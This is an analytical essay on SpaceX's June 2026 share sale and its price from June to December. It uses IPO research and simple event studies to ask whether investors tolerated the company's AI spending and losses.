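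Large technology companies with losses have an even better record. Ritter found that 417 of them beat the market by an average of 11.1 percentage points over three years, excluding IPOs from 1999 and 2000. But those two years are relevant to concerns about an AI bubble. Fortune (2026), using Ritter's data, gives a three-year return of −48% for the companies that listed in 1999. More recently, the 311 companies that listed in 2021 lost an average of 49% in their first year, according to HB Wealth.

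The cause of these poor returns is disputed. The fund manager Avantis Investors objects that the usual comparison matches companies by size and valuation but not by profitability. Newly listed companies may lag because unprofitable companies tend to lag, whether or not they have just listed. Avantis also uses Ritter's data to show that new shares typically outperform those of similar companies for six months before falling behind. A new share that lags from the start is therefore doing worse than usual.

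However, individual companies' returns vary widely around the average. Ritter's tables cover 3,876 companies with sales of at least $100 million that listed between 1975 and 2020. Three years after listing, 47% of them were at or below their first closing price, and about a quarter had lost more than half their value. Falls are so common that a fall in one company's shares can't reveal a change in investors' attitude to AI losses. It also wouldn't prove that the original buyers were intolerant of those losses, because they may have been very tolerant and later regretted it.

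Ritter's categories record whether a company made a loss, but not how large the loss was or how much the company was investing, and SpaceX is far outside the range of ordinary listings on both. Its valuation before the new money was roughly 90 times its 2025 revenue. Ritter's companion tables on technology companies, also titled *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), give a median ratio at the offer price of 12 in 2025 and 32 in 2000, the highest year on record. If investors were unusually tolerant in June, it was of the scale of the spending and the price they paid, and past averages are a weak guide to either.

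### When the most optimistic investors set the price

The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that a share's price can be well above what most investors think it is worth. This happens when investors disagree about a company, few of its shares are available, and those who think the price is too high cannot easily bet against it.

Suppose five investors value a share at $60, $90, $120, $150 and $180, and each wants at most one. Their average valuation is $120. If two shares are for sale, the highest price at which both will sell is $150. The other three investors don't affect the price, and it would stay the same even if the most pessimistic of them decided the company was worthless. Stronger disagreement raises the price. If the valuations were $40, $80, $120, $160 and $200, the average would still be $120, but the two shares would sell for $160.

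Pessimists can influence the price by selling short, which means borrowing a share and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. Suppose the investor who values the share at $60 borrows one and sells it. The market now needs three buyers instead of two, so the price in the original example falls from $150 to $120. The price also falls to $120 if an existing shareholder becomes free to sell a third share instead, even though nobody has changed their mind about the company.

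Index funds have the opposite effect. They hold the shares in a published index, so a fund that has to own one of the three shares would push the price back up to $150 without judging the company's prospects. HB Wealth reports that Russell, Nasdaq and MSCI agreed to admit SpaceX to their indexes within 15 days. The S&P 500, which requires companies to be profitable, did not relax its rules.

Miller's conditions fit SpaceX well. By Ritter's totals, companies that went public since 1980 raised about 15% of their combined market value at the end of the first day, and those that did so in 2025 raised about 9%. SpaceX raised less than 4%. Investors also had plenty to disagree about, including whether data centres in space would ever be profitable.

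One weakness of the argument is that it requires the optimists to be rather naive. A buyer who realises that almost everyone else values the shares at less has reason to doubt their own estimate. And a buyer who knows that many more shares will reach the market in a few months should refuse to pay $150 today. If everyone reasoned like this, the price would be close to $120 from the start.

Lock-ups are a good way to check how far investors look ahead, because the prospectus gives their end dates. Field and Hanka (2001), in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, examined 1,948 lock-ups, most of which lasted about 180 days. According to Nowak (2004), the sample runs from 1988 to 1997. Shares fell by an average of 1.5%, after adjusting for normal price movements, over the three days around the end of a lock-up, and trading volume rose permanently by 40%. The fall was much larger for companies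 with venture capital investors, who sold more aggressively than executives did.

Even a 1.5% fall when a lock-up ends is puzzling, because investors know the date in advance. Field said in CNN Money's *Be wary of IPO lockup end* (2000) that it "shouldn't be there at all". The fall may persist because trading on it usually costs more than the trade would earn. In later samples, the fall is smaller outside the dot-com years, and some of it comes in the days before the lock-up ends.

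The research supports a mild version of Miller's argument, in which extra supply lowers the price but investors anticipate most of it. A 1.5% fall on a $135 share is about $2. A much larger fall around one of SpaceX's release dates would be unusual by 1990s standards. However, SpaceX had unusually many locked-up shares compared with the number already trading, so extra supply could explain more of a fall than the historical average suggests.

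### How one listing affects the next

Much of the interest in SpaceX's listing came from the idea that OpenAI and Anthropic could learn from it what to expect. Lowry and Schwert (2002) partly support this idea in *IPO Market Cycles*. They found that periods of high first-day returns tend to persist, and that more companies go public after them. But they also found that the average first-day return at the time a company files for an IPO does not help predict that company's own first-day return. SpaceX's 19% first-day gain is therefore no reason for OpenAI to expect a similar one.

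Lowry and Schwert trace the cycles mainly to what companies and banks learn between filing and sale. For example, five AI companies might have filed when news arrives that businesses are buying far more AI services than expected. The banks raise all five offer prices, but by less than the news justifies, for the reasons Benveniste and Spindt gave. All five shares then jump on their first day, and other AI companies hurry to file. An observer might count the five jumps as separate votes of confidence, although one piece of news caused them all. The working-paper version, *IPO Market Cycles* (2000), also attributes the cycles to the time an IPO takes and the tendency of similar companies to list together.

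In 2003, Benveniste, Ljungqvist, Wilhelm and Yu reported that companies learn from other offerings when deciding whether to complete or withdraw their own. In related theoretical work, Benveniste, Busaba and Wilhelm argued that the first company in an industry to list bears most of the cost of finding out what investors think, and the others then use that information for free. Banks can spread this cost by bringing several similar companies to market close together.

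What investors learn from one company's IPO should apply to another company only where the two have something in common. SpaceX and Anthropic are both affected by the demand for AI and the cost of computing, but Starlink and Musk are specific to SpaceX. Withdrawals also distort the record. If AI companies postpone their IPOs when investors lose patience, the completed IPOs will mostly date from times when investors were patient, and averaging them will make tolerance for losses look more stable than it is.

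A rush of AI listings after June could also mean that owners wanted to sell while prices were too high. High valuations may reflect either real opportunities for growth or investors' mistakes, and common measures such as the ratio of price to accounting value can't tell them apart. In recent research that Swedroe describes in *Gaming the IPO Window*, the researchers instead estimated how overpriced shares were by using characteristics that have predicted poor returns in the past. The IPOs they estimated to be most overpriced went on to lose about 20% over five years, relative to what one would otherwise expect. Many AI listings would therefore show that money was available, but not that investors had thought carefully about the companies' losses.

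### Which observations would point to tolerance

The most direct evidence would be how SpaceX's shares react to news about AI spending. The ordinary IPO effects give investors no reason to sell on the day a company raises its data-centre budget. If the shares repeatedly kept pace with the market on such days, investors were probably willing to fund the spending, while repeated falls relative to the market would suggest they were not. Companies tend to announce revenue, profit and spending together, so the best evidence would come from days when the spending was the only real surprise.

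The share price also becomes more informative once most of the lock-ups have ended and short sellers can borrow shares cheaply. A price that stayed near $135 then would be better evidence of broad support than the higher first-day close in June.

A second sale of shares would remove another complication, the first-day gain that investors typically expect from an IPO. The market would already have set a price, so buyers would have to want the shares at close to their current value. Loans are also informative, because lenders earn the same interest however high the shares rise. An optimistic forecast therefore matters little to them unless it makes repayment more likely.

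Comparing SpaceX with other companies that listed in the same months would help separate tolerance for AI losses from a generally strong market. If loss-making companies outside AI also sold their shares easily, market conditions could explain SpaceX's success. The evidence of tolerance for AI losses would be stronger if investors accepted losses from AI companies that they refused to accept from others.

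## The June share sale: price, demand and first-day trading

SpaceX raised about $86 billion in June 2026, more than the $75 billion in most reports, because its banks used an option to buy extra shares. Investors had ordered more than three times as many shares as they received. The size of those orders is an unreliable measure of what investors thought about AI spending, because they were ordering a small part of the company at a fixed price and knew that index funds would soon have to buy too.

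### A single price instead of a range

American companies usually publish a price range before setting the offer price. SpaceX still seemed to be planning this on 1 June, when its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left blanks for the two ends of a range. Two days later it filed a single expected price of $135. Reuters' *SpaceX sets $135 price for blockbuster IPO, upending Wall Street convention* (2026) found few if any precedents for this among large American listings. The roadshow, in which managers present the company to investors, began on 4 June. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX tells banks it won't move its $135-a-share IPO price* (2026), SpaceX had told its banks that it would not change the price. It confirmed $135 on 11 June.

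Investors had some influence before SpaceX set the price. Reuters reports that in early meetings SpaceX indicated it wanted a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, while some investors wanted $1.5 trillion or less. A valuation of $1.5 trillion works out at about $115 a share, $20 below the $135 SpaceX chose. Either these investors accepted the higher price or others took their place. But anyone bargaining over a price has a reason to start low, as Benveniste and Spindt's theory of IPO pricing assumes, so some may have been willing to pay $135 all along. The research firm Renaissance Capital thought the single price and short roadshow might mean SpaceX had already secured large commitments (*SpaceX sets terms for record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026).

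SpaceX's first-day gain probably overstates investors' enthusiasm when compared with the average for companies that could adjust their prices, because its fixed price could not reflect any demand that emerged after 3 June. Suppose two companies both start with an offer price of $135, and by the end of the roadshow investors would pay $155 for shares in either. If one raises its price to $145 and the other stays at $135, the first gains 7% on the first day and the second gains 15%, although investors are equally keen on both.

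### What SpaceX sold

SpaceX initially offered 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion. It also gave the banks 30 days to buy up to 83,333,333 more at the same price. Banks normally sell these extra shares to investors upfront. If the price then falls, they can cover those sales by buying shares in the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they buy the shares from the company instead. SpaceX's banks had used the whole option by 15 June, one trading day after the debut, so they evidently saw little need to support the price.

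The sale totaled 638.9 million shares and $86.25 billion. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives gross proceeds of $85.7 billion, but in the prospectus this is the amount left after about $550 million in bank fees and other expenses.

All of the shares sold were new, so all of the money went to SpaceX. In many IPOs, part of it goes to early investors who are cashing out. Because the buyers here were paying for the company's future spending, the sale is a more direct test of their willingness to fund it.

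*SpaceX reveals its share price and record valuation* (Roytburg, 2026) reported a valuation of $1.77 trillion, which is the offer price multiplied by the 13.08 billion shares that would exist after the basic offering. About 1.3 billion of these are restricted shares that Musk can vote but does not yet fully own. Most will become fully his only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of a million people on Mars. The rest depend on further market-value targets and on data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Excluding these shares, the company was worth about $1.59 trillion at the offer price.

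New investors received 4.2% of SpaceX, or 4.9% after the banks used their option to buy more shares. According to SpaceX, earlier shareholders had paid an average of $6.48 a share, and buyers in the basic offering supplied 48% of all the money shareholders had ever put in. The new investors got just under 1% of the votes, and so almost no power to stop the company spending their money on AI, because Musk and a few others hold shares with ten votes each.

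### Who ordered and who received shares

The Next Web reported orders for nearly four times the shares on offer, which implies total demand of almost $300 billion. *SpaceX IPO draws orders for multiple times available shares* (Popa, 2026) described single orders of $10 billion or more. Individuals alone ordered over $100 billion, and many large institutions, including sovereign wealth funds, received more than $1 billion of shares each, according to Bloomberg (2026).

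Reports of individual investors' share of the offering range from 20% to 30%, mainly because they describe different stages of the sale. McGee, Sriram and Saini reported that SpaceX and its banks decided at the start to set aside as much as 30%. Shortly before trading began, *SpaceX cuts retail IPO allocation to low 20% range, source says* put the planned share in the low 20s, including clients of private banks. The final figure was about 20% worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026). *SpaceX IPO* (Evans, 2026) calls this a record. That share was worth about $17 billion, roughly a sixth of what individuals had ordered.

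If the total of nearly $300 billion includes the individuals' orders, institutions ordered a little under $200 billion and received about $69 billion, or just over a third. SpaceX thus favoured institutions over the public, despite its efforts to attract small investors. At five large American brokers, every customer who asked for shares received at least one. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Is Said to Allocate $600 Million to European Retail* (2026) reports that individuals in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland ordered just under $2.5 billion of shares and got about $600 million.

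SpaceX had also asked the banks to reserve up to 5% of the basic offering, or $3.75 billion of shares, for employees and people chosen by its executives. These buyers did not have to sign a lock-up for the reserved shares. They presumably knew the company better than most investors but were also more likely to be loyal to it.

Large order books overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want. Someone who wants $1 million of shares and expects to get a quarter of the order will ask for $4 million. If everyone does this, $75 billion of real demand produces $300 billion of orders. Because the orders were for shares at $135, they also don't show how much more investors would have paid.

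A prospective buyer told Reuters that major firms were "posturing" about having invested early, which may have given some firms another reason to order shares. Reuters attributed the rush partly to Musk's reputation, which supports the idea that investors were backing him. But four-fifths of the shares went to institutions, so his small investors alone are unlikely to have made the sale possible.

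### Index funds that would have to buy

Index funds would need to buy SpaceX shares regardless of their managers' views on AI. In March, Nasdaq announced that very large newly listed companies could join the Nasdaq-100, its index of large non-financial companies, after 15 trading days instead of at least three months, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (2026). A company qualifies if its market value would place it among the index's 40 largest members.

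A second, equally important change took effect on 1 May, when Nasdaq (2026) dropped its requirement that at least 10% of a company's shares be in its float, the shares that investors can trade. SpaceX would have failed this requirement, because the shares it sold were only 4.9% of the company and 8.6% of its listed class. Instead of the minimum, Nasdaq now caps the value it uses to set a company's weight in the index at three times the value of its float.

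Funds tracking the index would need about $10 billion of SpaceX shares, or a tenth of the float, according to a rough estimate based on Nasdaq's example. The example assumes that the funds hold $600 billion and that a company counted at $180 billion makes up about 1% of the index. At the first day's closing price, the shares SpaceX had sold were worth $103 billion. The cap counts SpaceX at three times that, $308 billion, or about 1.7% of the index. Because of the cap, the fraction of the float that the funds need would stay about the same if the share price rose or fell.

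The rules did not require these funds to buy in the IPO itself, and SpaceX joined the index in early July (Quartz, 2026). But Nasdaq had published the rules in advance, so investors in June could foresee about $10 billion of purchases within a month. They could plan to sell to the funds at a profit, even if they were unwilling to tolerate AI losses. This can explain only part of the demand, because the expected purchases were small compared with the $86 billion sale, although funds that track other indexes would add to them.

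### The first day of trading

The shares opened at $150 on 12 June, rose as high as $176.52 and closed at $160.95. Some early reports gave the close as $161.11. The first-day return was:

($160.95 − $135) ÷ $135 = 19.2%

More than half of the first-day gain came before ordinary trading began. Investors who received shares in the IPO were 11% ahead at the opening price. By the close, those who bought at the open had gained 7%, and those who bought at the day's high had lost 9%. Much of the gain went to investors the banks had chosen to receive shares, as research on earlier listings would suggest.

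If SpaceX had sold the basic offering at the closing price, it would have received an extra $25.95 for each share:

$25.95 × 555.6 million = $14.4 billion

The figure is $16.6 billion if the banks' optional shares are included. The $14.4 billion is about as much cash as the AI segment used in the second quarter. That figure probably overstates what SpaceX gave up, because the company might not have found buyers for all those shares at $160.95. The closing price reflects only what the last buyers of the day would pay, and many of them wanted shares because the banks had given them so few.

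The cost to existing shareholders was modest. At $160.95 a share, SpaceX could have raised its $75 billion by selling 466 million shares instead of 556 million, a difference equal to 0.7% of the company. A company selling a small stake can afford to price its shares low, and a successful debut may make its next sale easier. Forgoing $14.4 billion is therefore not evidence that SpaceX doubted investors would pay more.

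Investors traded over 500 million shares that day, more than three-quarters of the number sold in the IPO. The same share can change hands many times, so this does not mean that three-quarters of the original buyers sold. Some buyers had been unable to take part in the IPO. South Korean individuals bought a net $796 million of shares, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Drew $800 Million From Korean Investors on Trading Debut* (2026). They paid the market price without the IPO discount, so their purchases are better evidence of real demand than the order book, though not of why they bought.

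### What the money was for

The prospectus lists the expansion of "our AI compute infrastructure" as the first use of the money, followed by launch sites and rockets, then more satellites. SpaceX would use anything left over for general purposes. The company gave no amounts and told investors that management would have "significant flexibility" in spending the proceeds. In the 3 June version, the section on proceeds does not specifically name AI computing in orbit, so the money could equally go to data centres on the ground. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reported that the section does name it.

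The stated purpose of the IPO proceeds is weak evidence by itself of what the sale funded, because money is interchangeable. SpaceX could spend the proceeds on satellites and Starlink's earnings on chips, or the reverse, with the same result. A better test is which spending SpaceX would have found hardest to afford without the sale. In 2025 and early 2026, the satellite and rocket businesses together had no spare cash for AI, so in practice the new money was largely for AI, whatever its stated purpose.

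In its prospectus, SpaceX said it expected "a multi-year investment horizon" before the AI segment's adjusted EBITDA would be positive on a sustained basis. In the meantime, it would increase capital expenditure as fast as it could install power and computing equipment. Investors therefore had to accept not only the losses of 2025 but also a spending programme with no stated limit.

### Tolerance, or a liking for the rest of the company

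The sale is good evidence that investors were willing to tolerate AI losses. Buyers could see the AI segment's losses and the plan to spend much more, yet they supplied $86 billion at a price that some large investors had considered too high. They received under 1% of the votes, so they could not expect to limit the spending later.

But the same prospectus gave buyers a reason to expect the losses to shrink. Anthropic's original lease payments came to $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. The short notice period made that income uncertain, but a buyer who counted on it may have had little patience for losses and expected them to end soon.

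Most buyers probably gave the AI business a substantial positive value, rather than merely putting up with it to own Starlink and the rockets. As a rough guide, the February merger's split-adjusted price was about $105 a share, of which the rocket and satellite businesses made up four-fifths, or $84. An investor who paid $135 in June and thought the AI business worthless must have believed that the other businesses were worth about 60% more than in February. Some may have believed this, particularly as the February values were not market prices. But if most buyers saw AI as a reason to buy, "tolerance" is a slightly misleading word for their attitude.

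Scarcity is harder to rule out. Even if every order was genuine, $300 billion would have bought only about 17% of SpaceX at the offer price. The sale did not show whether investors would hold the other 83% at $135. Most of it belonged to people who had bought at much lower prices and kept their shares partly because of lock-ups.

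## The share price from June to December 2026

SpaceX shares closed at $132.01 on 4 December 2026, 2% below the price investors had paid in the June offering. In between, they had closed as high as $211.39 and as low as about $108. AI spending was the most likely cause of one large fall, on 5 August. But by then the shares had fallen by almost half from their June record, before SpaceX had published any results as a public company. Only a small part of the decline can therefore be confidently attributed to news about spending.

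### Six months of prices

The record close and the December price in the table come from Carter's *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (2026). Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026) gives the price on 31 July, and Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) gives the price on 4 August. The 5 August figure is calculated from the 13.6% fall that Newsday (2026) reported. The late October and November prices come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026).

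| Date | Price | Point in the story |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | $160.95 | First day's close |
| 16 June | $211.39 | Record close |
| Mid-July | below $135 | First trades below the offer price |
| 31 July | $108.37 | Last close before the week of the first results |
| 4 August | $125.33 | Close, shortly before the second-quarter results |
| 5 August | about $108.30 | Close after the results |
| 28 October | $145.23 | Eight days after the third-quarter results |
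| 27 November | $127.44 | Early price on the day after Thanksgiving |
| 4 December | $132.01 | Close |

An investor's return by 4 December depended heavily on when they had bought:

- At the offer price: ($132.01 − $135) ÷ $135 = −2.2%
- At the first day's close: ($132.01 − $160.95) ÷ $160.95 = −18.0%
- At the record close: ($132.01 − $211.39) ÷ $211.39 = −37.6%

Someone who bought at the close on 31 July was 22% ahead.

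Only buyers at the offer price gave SpaceX money, so their return matters most to the question of who will fund AI losses. Their 2% loss is smaller than many of the share's daily movements. During trading on 4 December the shares were down more than 5% at $131.29, according to *美股异动* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. They must have closed at $138 or more the day before, when buyers in the offering still had a small profit. The site connected the fall with news unrelated to AI spending. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, had told shareholders on 3 December that a committee was still assessing a merger with SpaceX and that the companies had not reached an agreement.

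The record close is a poor starting point for judging investors' patience. The shares rose 31% in the two trading days after their debut, with no new accounts to justify it. Very few shares were available, so the most optimistic investors could set the price, as in Edward Miller's theory. Much of the 38% fall since the record close reversed that two-day rise.

### How an event study works

Finance researchers use event studies to estimate how far a piece of news moved a share price. An event study starts with the first day investors could trade on the news. SpaceX published its results after the market's normal close on 4 August and 20 October, so the days to examine are 5 August and 21 October.

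The next step is to estimate what the share would have done without the news:

expected return = *a* + *b* × market return

Here *a* is the share's average drift, which is close to zero over a single day, and *b* measures how strongly the share follows the market. The market-adjusted return is the actual return minus the expected return. If *b* is 2 and the market falls by 1%, the expected return is about −2%, so a 5% fall in the share gives a market-adjusted return of about −3%. The researcher then checks what else happened that day, because any other cause of the share's movement, apart from the market, would be counted as part of the chosen event's effect.

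Researchers normally estimate *b* from several months of trading before the event. SpaceX had been listed for less than eight weeks when it published its first results, so the calculations here use an assumed *b* of 1 and subtract the return of the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies.

| Trading day | SpaceX | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | SpaceX minus Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
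| 5 August | −13.6% | −0.2% | −0.8% | −12.8 points |
| 21 October | +7.8% | +0.6% | +1.1% | +6.7 points |
| 22 October | about −9% | −1.2% | −2.6% | about −6.5 points |

A market-adjusted return also has to be large compared with the share's ordinary movements, and SpaceX's were large. On 21 July the shares rose 7% after seven straight days of falls (Quartz, 2026), although the company's main announcement had been the date of its results. SpaceX shares could therefore move 7% on almost no news, and only the August fall in the table is much larger than that.

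### The August results: more spending than expected

SpaceX's second-quarter revenue and earnings both beat Wall Street's forecasts (Evans, 2026), but its capital expenditure was $18.4 billion, compared with the $13.2 billion that analysts had expected (Fortune, 2026). Melissa Otto, head of research at Visible Alpha, an S&P Global unit that collects analysts' forecasts, told Fortune that the shares were falling because AI capital expenditure was more than double the expected amount.

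The 12.8-point fall may understate how much investors disliked the spending, because the revenue news should have pushed the price up. The wider market doesn't explain the fall, since the S&P 500 barely moved that day after closing at a record the day before.

However, an event study that starts one day earlier, from the close on 3 August, finds an effect little more than half as large. The shares had jumped more than 9% on 4 August, in the hours before the results, while the S&P 500 rose 1.8%. Some buyers were evidently hoping for good news and sold when they didn't get it. From the 3 August close of about $115, the shares fell by only about 6% over the two days while the S&P 500 gained 1.6%, a market-adjusted fall of about 7 points.

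The other complication is that early shareholders would be allowed to sell up to 911.5 million shares on 6 August. De Alba (2026), in *SpaceX Falls 10% as AI Spending Weighs on Outlook*, blamed both the spending and the coming share release for the fall. So did Carolane de Palmas of the broker ActivTrades, quoted in Sriram's Reuters report, *SpaceX slides as AI spending worries overshadow early returns*. But investors had known the release date since 20 July, when SpaceX announced the date of its results, whereas the size of the AI budget was new. The shares also began to fall in after-hours trading straight after the results, which fits Otto's explanation better.

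The reaction is still surprisingly large. A fall of $17 a share took about $220 billion off SpaceX's market value, while the company had spent only $5.2 billion more than expected. Finance chief Bret Johnsen forecast similar spending in the next two quarters, but even with that included, the total is a small fraction of $220 billion. Investors must have changed their minds about many years of future spending, or about whether SpaceX would ever earn a good return on it. Drew Cupps of Polen Capital, an investment firm that held the shares, told Reuters that the relationship between capital expenditure and revenue was unsustainable, and that either spending would have to fall or revenue would have to grow enormously.

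Johnsen answered that SpaceX now recovered the cost of new computing equipment in less than a year. According to Sriram, investors had until then mainly looked to Starlink's cash to fund AI, and management was now arguing that the data centres could pay for their own expansion. Investors doubted this on 5 August, which supports the idea that many of them had accepted AI losses in June because they thought Starlink could cover them.

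Investors still tolerated AI spending by some companies. In the same weeks, Fortune reports, they punished Alphabet and Tesla for their capital expenditure but rewarded Microsoft and Amazon, whose revenue growth was accelerating. Brian Therien of the investment firm Edward Jones, quoted in Newsday, thought investors were moving from rewarding companies for AI spending to assessing what the spending earned.

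### The October results: record spending and a rising price

SpaceX's AI segment spent more in the third quarter than in the second, but this time the shares rose. The company also reported a profit, and its total capital expenditure of $19.6 billion was close to what Johnsen had led investors to expect. AI revenue was $5 billion higher than in the previous quarter. That increase is equivalent to $20 billion a year, more than the $15.8 billion the segment had invested in the second quarter. Part of the growth came from buying Cursor, and the comparison uses revenue rather than profit, but Johnsen's claim about quick returns looked more plausible than it had in August.

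The rise on 21 October is weaker evidence than the fall on 5 August. After adjustment, it was half as large as the fall and no bigger than the unexplained jump in July. Some buyers of SpaceX may also have been betting on the terms of a merger with Tesla. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks advance as AI shares rebound on SpaceX earnings* (2026) reported that Elon Musk said on the results call that the two companies had formed special committees to discuss a merger. Musk called a merger "a good idea", and Tesla's shares rose 3.4% that day.

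Subtracting the Nasdaq's gain also slightly understates the reaction. Reuters' *Nasdaq leads Wall Street to higher close* (2026) attributes the improved mood around AI companies partly to SpaceX's own results and a strong forecast from Super Micro, which makes AI servers. When a company's news moves the index, subtracting the index's movement removes some of the reaction to that news.

The two results days suggest that investors objected to AI spending when it exceeded forecasts and revenue had yet to catch up, but accepted a larger amount once revenue had tripled. Two days are too few to establish a rule, but the October rise shows that SpaceX's shares did not fall every time the company spent more on AI.

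### Billions of shares come free

SpaceX released its locked-up shares in stages, whereas most companies' lock-ups end all at once. In Morningstar's *Why SpaceX’s earnings will likely be followed by a wave of stock*, Matthew Kennedy of Renaissance Capital called it the longest series of releases his firm had seen. One specialist told Fortune (2026) in July that releasing all the shares at once "could be catastrophic to the share price if everybody wanted to sell". Perry, an analyst quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2026), thought staggering the releases would only spread the impact over time.

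The main group of locked-up shares numbered about 4.7 billion, more than seven times as many as SpaceX had sold in June. The dates and percentages below come from the prospectus, as summarised by the trading platform Webull. The sizes of the 7% blocks are calculated from Carter's figures for December.

| Release date | Part of the main group | Number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | 20% | up to 911.5 million |
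| 20 August, 9 and 24 September, 9 and 24 October | 7% each time | about 330 million each time |
| 22 October | 28% | about 1.3 billion |
| 8 December | remaining 17% | up to 797.6 million |

Shareholders could have sold another 10% in August if the shares had closed at $175.50 or more, at least 30% above the $135 offer price, on five of the ten trading days ending on 6 August. The shares closed below $135 on all ten days, so the extra 10% moved to 8 December. Without it, the December release would have been only 328.4 million shares.

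The shares due for release on 8 December were worth about $105 billion at the 4 December price, more than SpaceX had raised in the IPO. Investors traded an average of 94 million shares a day in the preceding weeks, so selling the whole block would take more than eight days at normal volume. Another 7.8 billion shares remain locked up into 2027. Musk owns 6.4 billion of these and cannot sell before 12 June 2027, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Can't Sell SpaceX Stock Until June 2027*.

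Nicolas Owens, who follows SpaceX for Morningstar, thought in July that much of the slump might come from investors anticipating these releases. Many early shareholders had paid very little for their shares and held them for years, so Owens expected most of them to sell. Investors who expected the same had good reason to sell before them. According to Axios, short sellers were also "piling in" before the first release. Jay Ritter told Axios that short sellers eventually have to buy the shares back, which could support the price after the release.

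The later price movements fit that sequence quite well. By 28 October shareholders could sell about 3.9 billion additional shares, making the tradable supply roughly seven times as large as after the IPO. Yet the price rose from about $108 in early August to $145. If scarcity alone had held the price up in June, the added supply should have pushed it far down.

This is some of the best evidence that support for SpaceX at around $135 extended beyond a small group of enthusiasts. It would be stronger if more were known about who sold. Employees who were free to sell may have kept their shares because they believe in Musk or want to delay a tax bill. Index funds also bought some of the extra shares, because a company's weight in most indexes rises with the number of shares that can be traded. Invesco's QQQ, the largest fund tracking the Nasdaq-100, already held 39.7 million SpaceX shares on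 22 July, equal to 6% of those sold in the IPO. Owens nevertheless expected the supply from lock-ups to exceed what index funds would buy.

### The fall of 22 October

The largest release so far came on 22 October, two days after the third-quarter results. The shares fell about 9% that day, more than reversing the previous day's gain. The fall was far greater than the 1.5% average in Field and Hanka's sample, though the release was also unusually large. Investors traded about 197 million shares, twice the usual number. Even if all of them came from the newly released block, shareholders sold only 15% of it.

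Shares in AI companies generally fell sharply that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026) reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, fell about 7% despite a 26% rise in revenue, and that its spending plans added to worries about how companies would finance AI. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip makers, lost nearly 6%. CoreWeave, which, like SpaceX, rents out AI data centres, fell by more than 10%.

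The size of SpaceX's unexplained fall depends on the comparison. The shares did about 6.5 points worse than expected against the Nasdaq Composite, leaving room for a sizeable effect from the lock-up release. The gap shrinks to about 3 points against chip makers and disappears against CoreWeave. SpaceX owns rockets and satellites as well as data centres, so the Nasdaq probably understates the expected fall and CoreWeave overstates it. The lock-up release may have caused a few points of the fall, but a more exact estimate is impossible because it happened on the same day as the wider fall in AI shares.

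Fear of higher interest rates can be ruled out as the cause of the fall on 22 October. That fear tends to hurt the shares of companies whose profits are expected far in the future, but the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by more than 0.17 percentage points that day, its largest drop of the year. Investors were buying government bonds for safety as they sold technology shares.

### The wider market

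The sell-off on 22 October was part of a bad autumn for AI companies. Reuters described a rout in AI-linked shares the week before, centred on CoreWeave, and chip makers' shares fell for eight trading days in a row that month. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) called that Thursday's decline the "latest shudder for AI stocks" and reported that it was the S&P 500's worst day since July. SpaceX shares fell another 12% between 28 October and 27 November, a period that included a dispute over the financing of its data centres. That fall is net of a 6% rise early on 27 November, when AI shares recovered and contracts tracking the Nasdaq-100 gained nearly 3%, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Rise 6% as U.S. Trading Resumes After Thanksgiving* (2026).

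Over longer periods, though, SpaceX's price often moved differently from the wider market. On 4 August the S&P 500 set its first record in two months, while SpaceX closed 41% below its own record. From 5 August to 22 October, the S&P 500 lost 0.8% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.3%. SpaceX gained about 34% between 5 August and 28 October, and the six-day difference in end dates can hardly account for such a gap. Changes in investors' enthusiasm for shares in general therefore caused neither SpaceX's summer slump nor its recovery.

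Chip makers are a closer comparison for the summer, and their shares fell sharply after SpaceX's debut. Evans reports that UBS, the Swiss bank, described July as a month in which investors distinguished between companies earning a return on AI investment and those with growing cash-flow problems. On this view, SpaceX suffered because investors lost patience with much of the sector.

The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky instead told Axios that SpaceX was partly responsible for the fall in chip shares. He argued that investors paid for SpaceX shares by selling other assets that had gained a lot that year, particularly shares in chip makers. If he is right, the fall is not independent evidence that investors had turned against AI spending, because some of the sellers were buying into a company that planned more of it. His argument explains the weeks around the IPO better than the rest of July,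 when investors were selling SpaceX too.

Rising interest rates put pressure on share prices in the autumn, but their timing does not match SpaceX's movements. Between 5 August and 21 October the ten-year yield rose from 4.61% to about 5.15%, close to a 19-year high. At the lower rate, $100 due in ten years is worth $63.70 today; at the higher rate, $60.50, or 5% less. SpaceX's shares rose over the same period. They might have risen further if rates had not, but rates cannot explain why the shares halved earlier in the summer.

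SpaceX also cancelled a launch of its Starship rocket in July. An investor who sold because of this might have lost confidence in the plans for data centres in orbit, which depend on Starship, without objecting to SpaceX's level of spending on AI.

### How much of the decline AI spending explains

The shares lost $79 between the record close and 4 December. The market-adjusted fall on 5 August accounted for about $16 of that, or a fifth. Measuring from a day earlier, to remove the excitement before the results, reduces the figure to about $8.50, or a tenth. This is the only loss that can be tied with reasonable confidence to SpaceX's own AI spending, and the shares had more than recovered it by late October.

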